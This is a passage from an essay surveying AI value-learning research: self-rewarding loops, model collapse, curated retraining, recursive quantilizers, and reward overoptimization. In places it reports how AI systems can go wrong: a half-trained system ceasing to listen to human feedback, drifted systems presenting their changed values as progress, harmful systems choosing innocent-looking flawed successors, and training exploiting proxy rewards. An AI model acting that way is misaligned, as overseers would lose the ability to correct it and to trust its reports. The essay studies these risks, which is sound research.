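With λ = 1, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, 88% and 95% in three rounds. It is ahead of the table's leading answer after each of the first two rounds and behind it after the third. Each round of voting multiplies the majority answer's odds by the same factor, about 2.7, whereas in the table the factor grows as the model becomes more confident. He and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the answer that was in the majority at the start, as long as that answer keeps its majority and every update makes it more probable.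 The first condition requires many samples per question, because with only a few, the runner-up can win a vote by chance, and training then pushes the model towards it.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability per token, which is close to the reward in the derivation above. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

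In their next experiment, they trained the model separately on six problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems it had not trained on still changed from wrong to right. So sharpening on one question can make a model more decisive about others, which helps when the model already leans toward the right answer. With moral questions, the same effect could settle a model's view of dilemmas that its developers never looked at.

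The harm seems to come from training on majority answers that are wrong, not from self-training itself. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ordinary majority-vote training with a version that leaves out the questions where the vote was wrong. Ordinary training improved the model at first and then made it much worse, while the filtered version stayed stable. The filtering required an answer key, which questions of value do not have.

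### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic theory of the loop with log-probability rewards. It asks why self-rewarding models improve steadily when they might be expected to degenerate, and its answer rests on a quantity called the *policy condition number*:

κ_t = average over prompts of 1 / π_t(the model's most probable answer)

In the example, κ is 2 at the start, about 1.5 after one round and 1.02 after three. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that is certain of every answer. For long texts, κ can be very large. If a model gives each next token a probability of at most 90%, then any 100-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9^100, which makes κ at least about 38,000.

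The paper's first theorem concerns a single round of training on n samples. It shows that in the hardest cases, no algorithm can push the share of prompts on which the update fails below roughly

√(κ_0 · log|Π| / n)

where κ_0 belongs to the starting model and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. An unsure model therefore needs a lot of samples. If κ_0 is about as large as n, the update fails on a sizeable share of prompts whatever the developers do.

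By the paper's definition, an update "fails" on a prompt if the new model gives its own most probable answer a probability of at most one half. The threshold is one half because many systems write by choosing the most probable next token each time, which is guaranteed to produce the most probable full answer only if that answer has more than half of the total probability. Suppose a model begins with "He" 40% of the time and always finishes that sentence the same way, while it begins with "You" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between three endings. The most probable full answer starts with "He", at 40%, but a system that picks token by token starts with "You" and produces a 20% answer.

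The second theorem covers T rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

(1 / (γ · δ · √n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the runner-up. The number of rounds appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially as rounds increase. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

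That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. With κ_0 = 100, c = 0.01 and a million samples per round, the last term is 10 after one round, 1 after two and 0.1 after three, but the term 1/√c stays at 10 throughout. Other numbers give the same pattern. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ_0 can never exceed 1/c, and the last term is never larger than 1/√c. A poor starting model therefore still weakens the guarantee by lowering c.

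The theorem also doesn't determine which answer wins. Suppose a second model starts with 50% on asking and 30% on telling. After three rounds, both models give 98% to the answer they initially rated most likely, so both pass the test in the theorem, yet they give opposite advice. The starting model may have little effect on how confident the trained model is, but it still determines which answer that confidence is in. The paper covers part of this when it describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". It describes the later rounds as efficient statistical learning, but the reward in those rounds is still the model's own log-probability. More samples therefore make training better at finding the model's most likely answer, but they provide no evidence about what anyone else prefers.

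### What later rounds cannot add

Information theory states this limit in a general form. Let V stand for what people value, M_0 for the starting model together with the design of the loop, including any rubric, and M_t for the model after t rounds. *Mutual information*, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the later rounds depend on V only through M_0, the *data-processing inequality* gives

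I(V; M_t) ≤ I(V; M_0)

No amount of self-debate, voting or grading can then increase the information the model contains about human values. The inequality holds for any algorithm.

Suppose the friend is equally likely to want the truth or not, and nothing in the model's training indicates which. One bit of information would settle the question, and the model has none. A training loop may raise the model's confidence that he wants to know from just over 50% to 98% without adding any information about what he wants.

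Sharpening can also destroy information in practice. A sample of 1,000 answers from the starting model in the table would include about 300 for asking and 200 for silence, a good sign that the question is contested. After three rounds, a sample of the same size would include about 17 for asking and perhaps one for silence.

The inequality applies only while the loop is closed. A developer who compares several saved versions with human verdicts and keeps the best one adds a little information. So does a developer who draws new prompts from real users, since what people ask about is some evidence of what they care about.

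### What a model may already hold

Huang and colleagues raise the information limit themselves and answer it well. A model may contain "hidden knowledge" that it rarely uses in its answers, and self-training can bring this out. The difficulty is then computational. In the earlier debate about a very large number, finding its two prime factors was extremely hard, even though the number completely determined them and they added no new information.

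Calculating the probability a language model gives an answer is easy, but finding its most probable answer can be intractable, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model can therefore be better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Training it on its own judgements means it doesn't have to search every time. When Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one, they often got better results on reasoning tasks than by choosing the most probable token at each step. With one small model, correct solutions to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones.

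Sharpening could bring a model's moral answers closer to most people's, but only on questions where the model already favours the option most people prefer. Suppose a model answers 100 moral questions with two options each, and picks its favourite 60% of the time on every question. On 80 of the questions, most people prefer the same option. A randomly sampled answer then agrees with most people 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). After enough sharpening, the model always gives its favourite, and agreement rises to 80% without any new human verdicts. On the remaining 20 questions, though, agreement falls from 40% to zero, and further rounds cannot raise it.

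Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested the reply on moral judgements. They applied internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that predict one another, to four open pretrained models. One test used 2,024 items sampled from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday situations, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. When asked directly, the smaller of two Llama models did barely better than guessing. With labels from the search, all four models matched the human judgements on at least 81% of the items. They did better than chatbot versions of the same models, which their developers had trained further.

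The next table shows results on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by type of moral reasoning.

| Model and type of question | Asked directly | After the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense morality | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense morality | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, utilitarian comparison | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, utilitarian comparison | 76% | 82% |

The large gains on commonsense morality are strong evidence that pretrained models encode more information about ordinary moral opinion than appears in their direct answers. The method helped much less on utilitarian questions, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two similar situations. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences.

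People agree on most of the items. ETHICS uses labels from English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and includes only scenarios on which a clear majority of them agreed. It would probably not have included the question about the dying friend. The datasets were also public before developers trained these models, so the pretraining text may have contained some of the labels.

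The experiment therefore supports the reply for widely shared moral opinions, which people have written about at length. It gives little reason to expect the reply to hold for opinions people have not yet formed. Pretraining text is also full of cruelty and prejudice, so a training loop has to separate the values people endorse from everything else they have written. A sharpening loop does this using the model's own probability. Alizadeh and colleagues could check whether it did so correctly only by comparing the labels with human ones.

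### Why more copies need not help

A majority vote among several unreliable judges can be more accurate than one judge, but the gain depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong, the majority is right 92% of the time. If all eleven always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

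Copies of one model fall somewhere in between, because a vote among them removes some random error but strengthens any leaning they share. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being right on 75 questions out of 100 and a 10% chance on the other 25. Each copy is right 70% of the time on average, as before. A vote among eleven copies gets nearly all of the 75 right and nearly all of the 25 wrong, so it scores 75%, and a vote among a thousand would score the same.

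This is the same ceiling as in the example with 100 moral questions, since a large vote and a long sharpening loop both end at the answer the model gives most often. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. About ten of the eleven copies agree on the wrong answer to each of the 25 bad questions, and about ten agree on the right answer to each of the others. Judges built from different models help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but models that learned from similar text probably share many mistakes.

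### How a loop loses rare views by chance

In some loops, developers train each new model on text written by earlier ones, without any reward. They may do this unknowingly, because so much text on the web now comes from models. The resulting loss of variety and quality is called *model collapse*. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) credit Shumailov and colleagues and another team with the first evidence that models degrade severely when trained only on generated data.

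Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, worked out the mechanism for very simple language models, which choose each word by looking at the last few. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the next model trains on M sampled words, the chance that the word is missing from the sample is

(1 − p)^M

The formula holds for anything sampled independently, including whole answers. A moral view that appears in one answer out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 answers. If the next model trains only on that sample and cannot produce anything it has never seen, the view is lost permanently. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%, but the risk recurs every round.

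This process favors no answer, so on average an answer's share after the next round equals its share now, as in the earlier model of copies that discuss a question. Chance still moves the share each round. An answer with a 50% share typically moves by about 5 percentage points with 100 samples, and by half a point with 10,000. These movements accumulate until one answer is left. Because the average never changes, each answer's chance of being the last one equals its initial share. In the example of the dying friend, telling would take over in half of all such loops, asking in 30% and silence in 20%, whereas under sharpening telling always takes over.

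A modern language model gives every word at least a tiny probability, so words do not vanish as they do in Riis's simplest case. But he points out that longer patterns are more fragile. When a model has lost the context that supports an unusual phrase, it falls back on a shorter context and continues fluently with something more common. When he ran the loop for ten rounds on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, the text became more generic as rare contexts disappeared. If the same happens to moral writing, the word "autonomy" would survive long after the less familiar arguments about it had gone.

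Riis also studied what happens when a filter selects the text that the next model trains on. If authors publish what their models tend to produce, the text settles into a state where looking at more context no longer improves predictions. If publication instead rewards quality, correctness or novelty, structure over longer stretches can persist. He proves this for gradual filters, which sometimes let weaker text through, and doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations. For code and proofs, a test or a proof checker can do the filtering. For open-ended prose, he warns, a filter may reinforce whatever social and editorial preferences already favour. Moral writing is open-ended prose, so its variety would depend on who does the filtering.

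### When people choose what the next model learns from

Often the filter is a person. Users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures for each request and pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB consists of the pictures they picked. Ferbach and colleagues asked what happens if developers keep training new models on such choices. In their model, users see K candidates and choose according to a generalised form of the Bradley-Terry rule, with a reward r(y) that describes their taste. When K is large, the next model is

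π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(r(y))

Retraining a model for t rounds on the outputs users pick has the same effect as a single round of RLHF with penalty β = 1/t, so twenty rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.05. The process needs only the users' choices, so nobody has to write down the reward or train a model of it.

Suppose users rate asking the dying friend one point above both other answers. From the same start as in the table, asking rises from 30% to 54% after one round, 90% after three and 98% after five. The model ended up telling the friend when it judged itself, but here it ends up asking him because users' choices provide an outside reference in every round.

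The loop maximises only the curators' preference. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising towards the highest level the first model could reach, while the differences in reward between answers vanish. When one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, people still pick the lower-reward answer in 27% of paired comparisons, but the model eventually reflects none of those choices. An answer that the first model never gives cannot win, because users never see it. The curators may also be an unusual group. In another image dataset cited by Ferbach and colleagues, the raters were mostly Western, educated and well off, according to its documentation.

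In one of their experiments, a classifier program took the place of the users. They trained an image generator for ten rounds on its own pictures, keeping only those the classifier was most confident about. The reward was not designed to favour any type of picture, but the mix of animals and vehicles became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some types than others. A language model that rewards its own confidence may similarly come to favour moral views that are merely easy to state with certainty. When they added two real pictures for every generated one, the types stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose.

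In practice, a company also filters what its model learns. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled a loop in which an owner selects the training data and the public decides which outputs to keep and share. If both have the same favourites, only those survive, and variety disappears exponentially fast. If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. For example, if the owner's favourites are telling and asking, and the public's are asking and silence, the model ends up asking. If they have no favourites in common, the public can only choose among the owner's favourites.

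Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides disagree, such a loop cannot simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. The owner's advantage seems less general, because it comes from an idealised set-up in which each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. If both filters acted with equal strength on the training data and had many candidates to choose from, their effects would multiply, and the answer with the highest total reward would win regardless of who went first.

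Curators can also be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested loops in which attackers made some of the choices to steer the model. Adding a limited amount of real data moved the output closer to the distribution of the real data, but not enough to defend the model.

All of these models treat people's preferences as fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences change. They cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and they assume that users' taste moves a little towards the model's output after every round. When training uses only the pictures that users pick, any type of picture can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' taste. In an experiment with simulated users who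 initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over when the users initially preferred cats.

That experiment is a weak test of changing tastes. The simulated users started with a complete preference for one type and moved by only 1% per round, so users who never changed their minds would probably have produced almost the same result. The theory raises a more serious concern for value learning. If people gradually come to like whatever the model produces, their later choices no longer provide an independent check on it. A family that had read a thousand confident answers in favour of telling might well pick that answer too.

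Wei and colleagues prove that training with enough data from a fixed outside source leads to a single end point, whatever the initial tastes. In the experiment, training on 90% real pictures kept all types close to balanced, but the proof doesn't cover that mix. With the experiment's settings, the proof's condition holds only if generated pictures make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. That figure uses worst-case constants, and the experiment suggests that much more generated data can be safe, but developers would have to measure how much more.

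## Procedures designed for feedback that is never certain

Human judgments can stop a training loop from settling on the answer the model already tends to give, but those judgments may also be wrong. Relatives can misjudge what a dying man wants, raters can take shortcuts, and the people who write the principles can leave something out. A few proposals therefore describe learners that treat no feedback as final.

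### Why no verdict counts as final

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed what such a learner would need. He uses "normativity" for correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, the grammar rules adults teach them have exceptions, and adults sometimes correct them wrongly. Nearly all children still learn to speak well, and some end up writing better than their teachers.

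He concludes from this that no type of feedback deserves complete trust. A system should treat a verdict as evidence that later evidence can outweigh. One way to do this is *virtual evidence*, where a person gives only the strength of the evidence and not the conclusion. Suppose a system thinks its advice to the dying friend's family was equally likely to be good or bad, and a relative then complains. If the system treats a complaint as four times as likely after bad advice as after good, the odds that the advice was bad become 4 to 1, or 80%. Later evidence that is eight times as likely after good advice as after bad lowers the chance to 33%. If the system had taken the complaint as proof that the advice was bad, no later evidence could have changed its conclusion.

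Treating feedback as weak evidence is not enough. The system also has to learn how to interpret it, because it may not mean what it seems to. A rater may be careless just before lunch, for example, and "weird" can mean either unusual or bad. This leads to Demski's other difficulty, which is that training needs a *loss function*, a formula that scores a learner's errors, and he thinks nobody can define one perfectly at any level. Developers who cannot write down what people value can have the system learn it, but they must still specify how it learns, such as how far to trust a relative's account of the friend's wishes. If the system learns that too, they must specify how it learns whom to trust. Each step helps a little but adds a new top level that somebody must specify by hand.

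Demski wants a single learner for all these levels, so that a lesson from one carries over to the others. People should also be able to criticise how the system reached an answer, including how it handled earlier criticism. If a separate module handled criticism, people would have no way to criticise that module.

Jérémy, who reviewed the post for the Alignment Forum in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, doubted the language example. He argued that journalists and novelists treat facts by different standards, so a system that outdid people at language would be meeting many separate norms rather than approaching one ideal. That seems right, and it makes the example more like ethics, but it doesn't weaken the case against trusting any single kind of feedback.

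### Recursive quantilizers, one round at a time

Demski sketched a procedure based on *quantilizers* to show that his requirements were not impossible to meet. A quantilizer uses a value function to score options drawn from a "safe distribution", a source of options that are rarely disastrous. It then picks at random from the top p%. Picking the highest-scoring option would be riskier, because an error in the value function may have put it first. If 0.1% of the options are catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 10%, the chance of picking a catastrophic option is at most 1%, even if all of them are in the top 10%.

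In Demski's procedure the options are themselves AI systems that answer questions. Each can answer an ordinary question, propose a safe distribution over systems like itself, and propose a value function for scoring them. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), his revised version, works like this:

1. People supply a starting distribution over systems and a value function.
2. A quantilizer picks from the top p%, which gives a new distribution.
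3. The program draws two systems from it independently. One proposes a safe distribution and the other a value function.
4. The quantilizer applies that value function to that distribution. The results over all possible draws make up the next distribution.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the distribution stops changing.

For example, ten systems might advise families like the dying friend's, each with a probability of 10%. A panel of people has settled 20 such cases, and the starting value function counts how many of those verdicts a system matches. With p = 20, only the two highest-scoring systems remain, A with 18 matches and B with 17. Each now has a probability of 50%, even though A matches one more verdict than B.

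The program then draws A to propose a distribution and B to propose a value function, which happens a quarter of the time. A proposes ten variants of itself. B's value function leaves out five verdicts that the panel gave in a hurry, before hearing what the patient had said. A matched all five but only 13 of the other 15. One variant matches 14 of the 15 and none of the five, so it ranks first under B's value function, although counting all 20 of the panel's verdicts would have put it well behind A. This variant and the runner-up each receive 12.5% of the next distribution, and the other three possible draws supply the rest.

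This is the reinterpretation of feedback that Demski wants. The procedure takes people's verdicts literally in the first round, so people can always rule out a system they dislike, and it can interpret the same verdicts more carefully in later rounds. The example shows an improvement only if B is right about the five hasty verdicts. A distribution that has stopped changing isn't proof that B is right, since Demski expects "lots of crazy fixed points". For example, a population of systems that all favour silence and choose successors that do the same would also be stable.

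### The faults Demski found

In his first version, harmful systems in the starting distribution could choose innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, leaving later feedback nothing to act on. The revised version lets people judge the starting systems directly and gives them examples of good and bad reasoning to learn from.

A quantilizer limits the risk of one choice, but the risk can grow over repeated rounds. If the safe distribution in each round carries the risk left by the previous one, a 1% risk after the first round becomes 10% after the second and 100% after the third, when there is no longer any guarantee. The systems might get better at spotting disasters with each round. Demski tentatively suggests requiring every round to halve the risk. Starting from 1%, this would keep the total over all later rounds below 2%. But the systems from the previous round estimate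 that risk, and one bad estimate could itself be a disaster.

Random choice also does more damage here than in a single decision, because a poor value function selects poor systems, which then supply the next value functions. Demski calls the result value drift. If 90% of systems are sound at the start and one unsound system in either role makes the outcome unsound, 81% are sound after one round, 66% after two and 43% after three. The process improves only if sound systems repair errors faster than unsound ones spread them.

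The safe distribution may be impossible to find. Demski expects that for every system with roughly the right values, there are many equally coherent systems with different values. If one system in a million is good enough and one in a thousand is catastrophic, a quantilizer selective enough to find the good ones gives no protection against the catastrophic ones.

This assumes that people give their feedback at the start. In practice, they would add more as they saw results. Demski warns that a half-trained system could "stop listening to human feedback on important matters" where it was confident that the people were wrong. He suggests often restarting training from scratch early on. By the end of the post, he suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

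A commenter who was summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter raised another objection, asking why a system should handle feedback at levels where it never receives any. A relative can say that a piece of advice was bad. She can perhaps add that her complaints are harsher when she is tired, and even that she is a poor judge of when she is tired. A few levels further up, most people would have nothing useful to say.

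Demski replied that the system could apply lessons from lower levels to higher ones, such as a general suspicion of any reasoning that leads it to manipulate people. But a system that extrapolated faithfully might copy people's confusion at the higher levels. He therefore wants it to act on the feedback people *would* give if they could keep more levels in mind, to the extent that they would accept people with that ability as better reasoners. Nobody can observe that feedback, so this reply is hard to test.

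### Agreement as a convention

Another approach is to start with the values people have now and study how they come to agree. Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, study a couple, Adam and Eve, who both want the dishes to go to whoever minds them less and the last cookie to go to whoever wants it more. But there is no common unit for measuring how much two people want something, and knowing each other's preferences perfectly wouldn't give them one.

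Adam and Eve do have opinions about it, which take the form of a ratio:

(what the cookie is worth to Eve) / (what the cookie is worth to Adam)

Say Adam puts this at 0.6 and Eve at 1.4, so each thinks they want the cookie more. They talk, and each moves towards the other. In one of Narens and Skyrms's examples, Adam moves by an eighth of the gap each time and Eve by two eighths, which leaves five eighths of it. After one exchange Adam is at 0.7 and Eve at 1.2, and they eventually meet at about 0.87, so Adam gets the cookie. If Adam had moved twice as far as Eve instead, they would have met at about 1.13 and Eve would have got it.

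Narens and Skyrms prove that the gap vanishes under any rule that always shrinks it without sudden jumps. The theorem doesn't determine where the two will meet, which depends on where they start and how readily each yields. People in this position can "learn", as the paper puts it, "something that is not a preexisting truth", and may later take it for a fact.

A third person can expose the mistake. Suppose Adam and Eve agree that one of her units equals two of his, and Adam and Susanne agree that one of his equals two of Susanne's. One of Eve's units should then equal four of Susanne's. If Eve and Susanne have privately agreed on three, at least one of the three pairs did not find the true rate.

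Narens and Skyrms regard such agreements as social contracts and see no harm in many being possible. In *The pursuit of happiness* (2020), they argue that these conventions make a workable form of utilitarianism possible. As a method for learning values, though, the account offers no way to tell a good convention from a bad one. It rewards stubbornness, as when GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in debates with another model and so decided most of the outcomes. It also leaves out anyone who isn't part of the conversation, so two relatives could agree perfectly about what to tell the dying friend without asking him.

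### Giving weight to past and future values

People also disagree with themselves over time. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. His rule is to choose the option a with the highest

Σ_s P(s if a) · [w₁U₁(a, s) + w₂U₂(a, s) + … + wₙUₙ(a, s)]

where P(s if a) is the probability she now gives to state s if she chooses a, Uᵢ is how much her self at time i values the result, and the weights w add up to 1. Beliefs don't need averaging, because her present beliefs already take account of her evidence. If she used only her present values, however, her other selves could complain that she had ignored theirs.

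One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, spent years preparing to be a musician but recently decided she wants to study physics. On the same day, she receives offers from a band and a university. Suppose her past self values the band at 10 and physics at 2, while her present self, who expects no further change, values them at 3 and 8. The band is the better choice if her past self's values get more than about 38% of the weight, and physics is better otherwise.

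Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on the weights. Instead, he suggests considerations for setting them, mainly how closely two selves are connected through shared memories, shared values or sacrifices that one made for the other. Blandine gave up time with her friends to practise and study, and he thinks she can reasonably take that sacrifice into account, much as a granddaughter might consider the wishes of a grandmother who set aside her own interests to teach her outside school.

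This rule is sensible advice for someone who can think about her own life, but it gives little guidance for a training procedure. Developers who expect a model to become more flattering could give that future model a large weight or none, and either choice would satisfy the rule. The rule gives no reason to consider later values better than earlier ones. It also requires measuring the different selves' values on one scale, so the cookie problem arises even within a single life.

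### Where reflection should lead

If people's present values conflict, one can ask what they would value after thinking it through. Reflective equilibrium is both the end state described at the start and a method for reaching it, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever she is less sure of. For example, she might believe that nobody should withhold medical facts from a patient, but also that it was right not to tell a man who had begged not to know. She could drop her judgement about the man, or change the principle so that patients may decline to be told. She reaches equilibrium when she no longer wants to revise anything.

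*Coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes converge. For example, families might never agree on whether to tell a patient or stay silent, but they might all come to want someone to ask the patient.

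Both ideas describe an end state, but neither includes a way to check whether anyone has reached it. There may also be more than one such state. A woman who first hears from patients who resented having information withheld may revise the judgement. If she had first heard from patients who were grateful for it, she might have revised the principle instead, and her views could end up consistent either way. Jérémy raises the same worry about machines, since systems that examine their own reasoning need not reach the same conclusions about norms.

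### Does a roughly aligned system correct itself?

According to one optimistic argument, a system can learn human values without anyone specifying them exactly in advance. If it aims at whatever people value and treats its picture of those values as incomplete, it has a reason to look for more evidence and accept correction, so its errors should shrink. If this works from any reasonably good starting point, those starting points form a *basin of attraction*, like the sides of a bowl where a marble always rolls to the bottom. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, which should help them start inside the basin.

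In the version based on probability theory, a learner that gives the truth some initial chance, and updates correctly on enough informative evidence, will become confident of the truth. But updating correctly requires knowing how the evidence relates to people's values. Suppose a system starts undecided about whether the dying friend wants to know, and assumes that relatives report his wishes accurately 80% of the time. Each report then changes the odds by a factor of four. In fact the relatives dread the conversation, and would report 70% of the time that he'd rather not know, whatever he wanted. After ten reports, seven against three, the system puts the odds at 256 to 1 that he doesn't want to know. More reports make the error worse, and after twenty in the same proportion the odds are about 65,000 to 1.

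The system could learn how reliable relatives are, perhaps by comparing their reports with what some patients say themselves. That would correct this mistake, but the system would then have to trust its method for judging reliability. Demski makes a related criticism of a common assumption in value learning, that people make errors but are more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. He thinks the assumption works fairly well for current systems, but that a very capable system relying on it would misread every situation in which most people get things wrong.

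There may well be a basin, but both the values and the standard of learning have to be inside it. Demski believes enough human input at the start would put a system there, but admits that nobody knows how much is enough. The commenter from his newsletter doubted that anyone needs a method that works at every level of capability. Developers could restrict a system to situations they have approved, notice when the method fails, repair it and then extend the list. This seems the more practical plan, provided people can recognise a failure. That is difficult with values, because a system whose values had gone wrong might describe the change as progress.

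### Telling moral learning from drift

In half of their answers, two hypothetical models advise families to ask a dying friend how much he wants to know. After training, both do so in 98%. Developers trained one on accounts by patients who wished someone had asked them, and the other on its own probabilities. Most people would say that only the first model had learned anything, even though the final answers are the same.

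One test for drift is whether the earlier self would approve of the change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who takes everything seriously but would like to value frivolity slightly more, and expects that spending time with his friend Gail will help. Giang approves of the change in advance, so it would be odd to call it drift. Developers could run this test by keeping the original version of a model and showing it the newest version's answers. They would need the original because small shifts add up. If each version is compared only with the one before, and shifts of up to two percentage points pass, twenty rounds can move an opinion by forty points without failing the test. The test can also reject real improvements. Someone who has never heard from patients may dismiss a view that she would accept after listening to them.

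Approval from the later self is much weaker evidence. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that one, but this gives her little reason to conceive now. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the same difficulty in government policy. Under one proposed test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge it legitimate, but a nudge that changes their values can also cause them to approve of it. A model whose values have drifted will likewise rate its new values favorably.

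The people concerned can judge instead, which at least brings in information from outside the model. The friend knows things about his own wishes that are not in any version of the model. This test fails if the model has already influenced the judges, so developers would have to ask people who have had little contact with it. Even then, a majority can be wrong, and a test that always treated current opinion as correct would count every moral reformer's views as drift.

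The remaining candidate is to look at how the change came about. Pettigrew compares two lifelong atheists who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill asks out of terror, and Pettigrew argues that fear is overriding his values without changing them. Brenda was in good health when Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her to convert, and she had a car accident on her way home. Their requests are identical, but hers comes from a real change in what she values. Demski's feedback on reasoning applies the same idea to machines, with people marking which steps in a system's reasoning are acceptable. They would still have to agree on which steps those are and understand the system well enough to see them.

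Some causes are easy to rule out. If a model's new opinion depends on which speaker went first, or disappears when training is repeated with different random samples, it isn't a response to reasons. Of the three tests, this one also best distinguishes the two models that now advise asking. Developers could train both again without the patients' accounts. The first would presumably stay near 50%, while the second would go to 98% as before, because it never used the accounts. That result would show that the accounts caused the first model's change. Someone would still have to decide how much weight they deserved, and patients who were glad that nobody asked them may never have written one.

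## Evidence that self-generated rewards drift from what they measure

Reward drift is the growing gap between the score a training loop gives its own answers and an independent score of the same answers. It is easier to study than a change in values because researchers can rescore the answers outside the loop. The independent score may come from an answer key, human graders or a larger model, and the measurement of drift can be no more reliable than that source.

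In a self-judging loop the judge changes along with the answers, so the loop's own score is hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives its answers an average of 3.0 out of 5 before training and 4.2 after three rounds. The developers have kept the original model, which gives the new answers 3.5. The rise then has two parts:

4.2 − 3.0 = (3.5 − 3.0) + (4.2 − 3.5)

The answers improved by 0.5 when scored by the original model. The other 0.7 of the increase comes from the judge now giving higher scores than the original model would. If a panel of people rated the answers 3.0 before training and 3.2 afterwards, the gap between the judge's scores and the panel's would have grown from 0 to 1.0. Rescoring with the original model would miss part of that gap, because it also scored some of the new answers higher than people did.

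### How far a fixed judge can be trusted

The best measurements of such a gap come from experiments in which the judge stays fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

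They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

gold score with best-of-n = d · (α − β · d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d · (α − β · log d)

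The starting model scores 0 on average, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means further optimisation undoes them sooner. Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, to take made-up values, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83, and picking the best of about 150 raises it by 1.00. Picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66, even though that answer has the highest proxy score of the three. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, it reaches 1.48 at a distance of about 7.4 and falls back to zero at about 20.

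Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not raise it at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

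Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise vary equally, then under simple assumptions the gold score rises half as much as the proxy, without ever falling.

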